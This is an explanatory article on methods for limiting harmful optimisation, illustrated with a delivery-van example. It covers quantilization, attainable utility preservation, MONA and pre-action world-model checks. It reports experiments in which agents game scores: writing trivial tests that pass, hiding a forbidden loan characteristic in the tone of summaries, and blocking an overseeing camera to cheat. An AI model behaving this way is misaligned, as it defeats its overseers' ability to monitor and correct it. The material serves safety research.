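A plan on the boundary may get less than this, because only part of its probability fits into the top fraction. If several plans tie at the boundary, a formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to D.

Now let c(a) be the cost that the score omits, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

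Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The average omitted cost is therefore at most 1/q times the average under the trusted distribution, or 100 times for q = 0.01.

Suppose the drivers take the school street on 0.1% of trips, the direct road on 60% and the hill road on the rest. Their average omitted cost is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 minutes, so the limit for q = 0.01 is 2 minutes. The school street is the fastest route, so all of its 0.1% falls within the top 1%. The quantilizer therefore sends the van down it on one trip in ten, and the average omitted cost reaches the limit of 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes.

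| q | Trips past the school | Mean travel time | Average omitted cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the drivers) | 0.1% | 38.8 min | 0.02 min | 38.8 min |
| 0.1 | 1% | 37.95 min | 0.2 min | 38.15 min |
| 0.01 | 10% | 37.5 min | 2 min | 39.5 min |
| 0.001 | 100% | 33 min | 20 min | 53 min |

The case for trusting people's habits is that they reflect concerns nobody wrote down. According to *When to use quantilization*, a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but is unlikely to omit mistakes they often make themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. Nobody has to inspect each apple, but someone has to find a mostly good heap, and the same work raises the question of where such trusted distributions would come from.

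### Where quantilization fails

In the table, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 does worse than the drivers it learns from, because the dangerous route is the only one in the trusted distribution that is faster than the direct road. A smaller q therefore mainly adds danger. If 2% of trips used a safe 35-minute back road, the total for q = 0.01 would drop to 36.8 minutes. The method works best when people already use good plans fairly often. If they would find a brilliant plan only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it at most once in 10,000. Picking it reliably takes a q of about one in a million, which allows the omitted harm to be as much as a million times the drivers' average.

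Expected harm also adds up over repeated choices, even though the bound holds for each trip. Over 30 deliveries, the drivers have a 3% chance of passing the school at least once, while the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a 96% chance. The problem is much worse when harm requires several steps. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre takes three independent steps, each of which drivers take 1% of the time. Drivers complete it once in a million trips, but an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 could complete it every time.

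The agent can instead sample whole plans, which keeps the original bound but spreads the selection across every step, so each step is only weakly selected. With ten independent steps and a q of 0.01, an even spread amounts to choosing from the top 63% at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for sequences of decisions, where the agent chooses a complete policy and the unknown cost is a penalty term.

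The guarantee also depends on the assumption that omitted effects are never beneficial. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the omitted benefit has a known upper limit. If a trip can have an omitted benefit worth up to one minute, the possible loss for q = 0.01 rises from 2 minutes to 101. Small benefits on 99% of the drivers' trips could offset a huge loss on the other 1% in the average, and the quantilizer may pick exactly that 1%. If the benefits have no limit, copying the drivers is the only strategy that still has a guarantee.

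Carey also tested the method in three games with misleading scores. A car had to reach a finish line, but its score rewarded being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning. In a pinball game, players could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents that maximised the score exploited it in all three games and did badly at the real task.

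The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human games, depending on the task, and always did better than the maximisers. But they clearly beat an agent that copied all the human games only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than that agent. The guarantee applied only in pinball, so the theory did not predict where the method would help. The agents were only approximate quantilizers, because each was a network trained on a limited sample of games.

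*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) objects more broadly that methods that weaken optimisation restrict an agent's good planning as well as its bad planning, and it does not expect them to be worth the loss in performance. These methods also rely on harmful shortcuts being harder to find than the intended behaviour, but the school street example shows that a harmful shortcut can be easy to find.

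### Penalising lost options

Another approach lets the agent optimise but penalises large side effects. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the adjusted reward as

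R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

Here R is the ordinary reward and a₀ is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could then collect if it pursued extra goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a farm track takes 34 minutes and the direct road takes 38, but the track's gate locks behind the van. The extra goals are returning to the depot, reaching a fuel station and serving a second customer. If the van waits, it could earn 10, 8 and 6 points on these goals, a total of 24. After the farm track it could earn 2, 8 and 1, a total change of 13, and after the direct road 9, 8 and 6, a change of 1. With λ at 12 minutes, the penalties are 12 × 13/24 = 6.5 minutes for the track and 12 × 1/24 = 0.5 minutes for the direct road. Adding these to the travel times gives 40.5 minutes for the track and 38.5 for the direct road, so the van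 takes the direct road.

The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could have a reason to collect resources or protect its own abilities.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates the choice of what to compare the result with from the choice of how to measure the difference when designing such a penalty. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to its earlier state, it does not grow with the amount of damage, so once the agent has broken one vase for good, breaking ten more adds nothing to the penalty. Both AUP and the paper's proposed measure avoid this problem and two other bad incentives when they compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The paper does not claim to have found every bad incentive.

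The extra goals don't have to match what people care about. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single randomly generated goal. They report that their agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with only modest extra computation. This probably works because drastic changes to an environment affect an agent's ability to pursue most goals, including random ones.

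However, an action can be harmful without changing what the agent can do. Driving past the school leaves the depot, the fuel station and the second customer about as easy to reach as the direct road does. The penalty is again about half a minute, so the school street scores 33.5 and the van takes it.

Overman and Bayati replace the extra goals with ratings from several reviewers, which can cover harm to other people. The penalty depends on how far the reviewers' ratings of an action differ from their ratings of the safe default. Their method also adjusts λ as the agent works:

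new λ = old λ + η·(loss − α)

The loss measures the harm just observed, α is the acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change if one action in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss will not exceed α if the default is always safe and every other action gets some penalty. The second condition fails if all the reviewers rate a dangerous action the same as the default.

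They tested this on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions for usefulness, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed them for different kinds of harm. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
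|---|---|---|
| Always take the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed about two fifths fewer violations with no loss of reward. At the 5% target, it lost about a quarter of its reward. Rewards varied by roughly 7 to 13 points between runs, so the small differences could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions counted as violations, so the results depend on that judgement. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after observing harm, which is too late if the first accident is catastrophic.

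### Judging one step at a time

Some harmful plans work only as a sequence of steps. For example, an agent might first weaken a test it will later have to pass. In *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent through rewards, a good result at the end also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, so the agent can learn such a plan even if nobody understands why it works.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, break this link. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

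immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this judgement without seeing what actually follows, and later rewards have no effect on the earlier step. Suppose an agent has found that an odd turn out of the depot leads to a fast delivery. Ordinary training reinforces the turn. Under MONA, the turn gets a good score only if the dispatcher can see in advance why it would help.

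The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments:

- Programming: a language model wrote tests for a program, and then the program itself. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and the program passed them, but not on how much the tests covered. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed. MONA earned a lower training reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests.
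- Loan decisions: a model summarised an application without a personal characteristic that it was not allowed to use, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, this characteristic predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the characteristic in the tone of its summaries. MONA's decisions did not depend on it.
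- Camera Dropbox: an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. It could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

In the loan experiment, a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the characteristic. The researchers once reversed this penalty by accident, rewarding such mentions instead, and the results hardly changed. The monitor therefore contributed little to the outcome.

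*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the camera task. The first two rows come from data that the original team released, and the third comes from Heath's pilot experiment.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

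The researchers calculated exact approval by working out the value of each action from a policy they already knew to be good, but few real tasks have such a policy. Heath instead trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it rarely completed the task either. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. An agent this weak has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe. With more training, the agent might master the task or start blocking the camera.

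The approval must not depend on the real outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the copy's result as the approval. The agent learned to pass the hidden information to the copy, and the cheating returned.

MONA also cannot prevent harm within a single step. A dispatcher who knows the school street as a shortcut but forgets about the children will fully approve the turn towards it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent gains nothing by influencing states and rewards after the current step, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

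An agent trained with MONA will not learn good plans that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts at the time. They expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. In 2025 they considered it probably unnecessary for existing systems and presented it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more favourable to limiting the training horizon than to weakening optimisation in general, because a short horizon need not reduce performance on short tasks.

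### Simulating before an irreversible step

An agent can also choose its actions without simulation and use a world model only as a check. Before it places an order or deletes a file, it predicts the result and stops if the result looks unacceptable. Li and colleagues list this kind of check as a use of text world models. Because the agent isn't searching for plans with good predicted results, it is less likely to choose one that the model gets wrong.

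That advantage disappears if the agent keeps trying until something passes, because each new attempt adds another chance that the check wrongly passes something. A rejection should therefore be referred to a person or lead to a safe default.

False alarms matter too. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the check misses 20% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones. It stops 8 harmful actions, lets 2 through and raises about 500 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable for large bank transfers, but a person who has to review 500 harmless file deletions may start approving them without looking.

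The usual accuracy figures for language models combine results for harmful and harmless actions, so neither error rate can be worked out from them. The nearest measurements come from whole-task tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues, in which simulations reported false successes in TextWorld and led a shopping agent to fail tasks that it could do in the real shop. Neither test examined a check on single actions.

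A check can also be based on past failures. Li and colleagues describe WorldMind, which turns failures into written rules, such as having to hold a knife before slicing something. This suits mistakes that would do little harm the first time. For an irreversible action, the rules have to come from elsewhere, such as a test copy of the system or a person's knowledge.

Even a perfect simulation of the school street would only predict that the van arrives after 33 minutes, and a check that uses the same score as the planner would approve the trip. If the check shows the operator the predicted route before the van leaves, including when it will pass the school, an operator who forgot to include the children in the score may still notice the omission.
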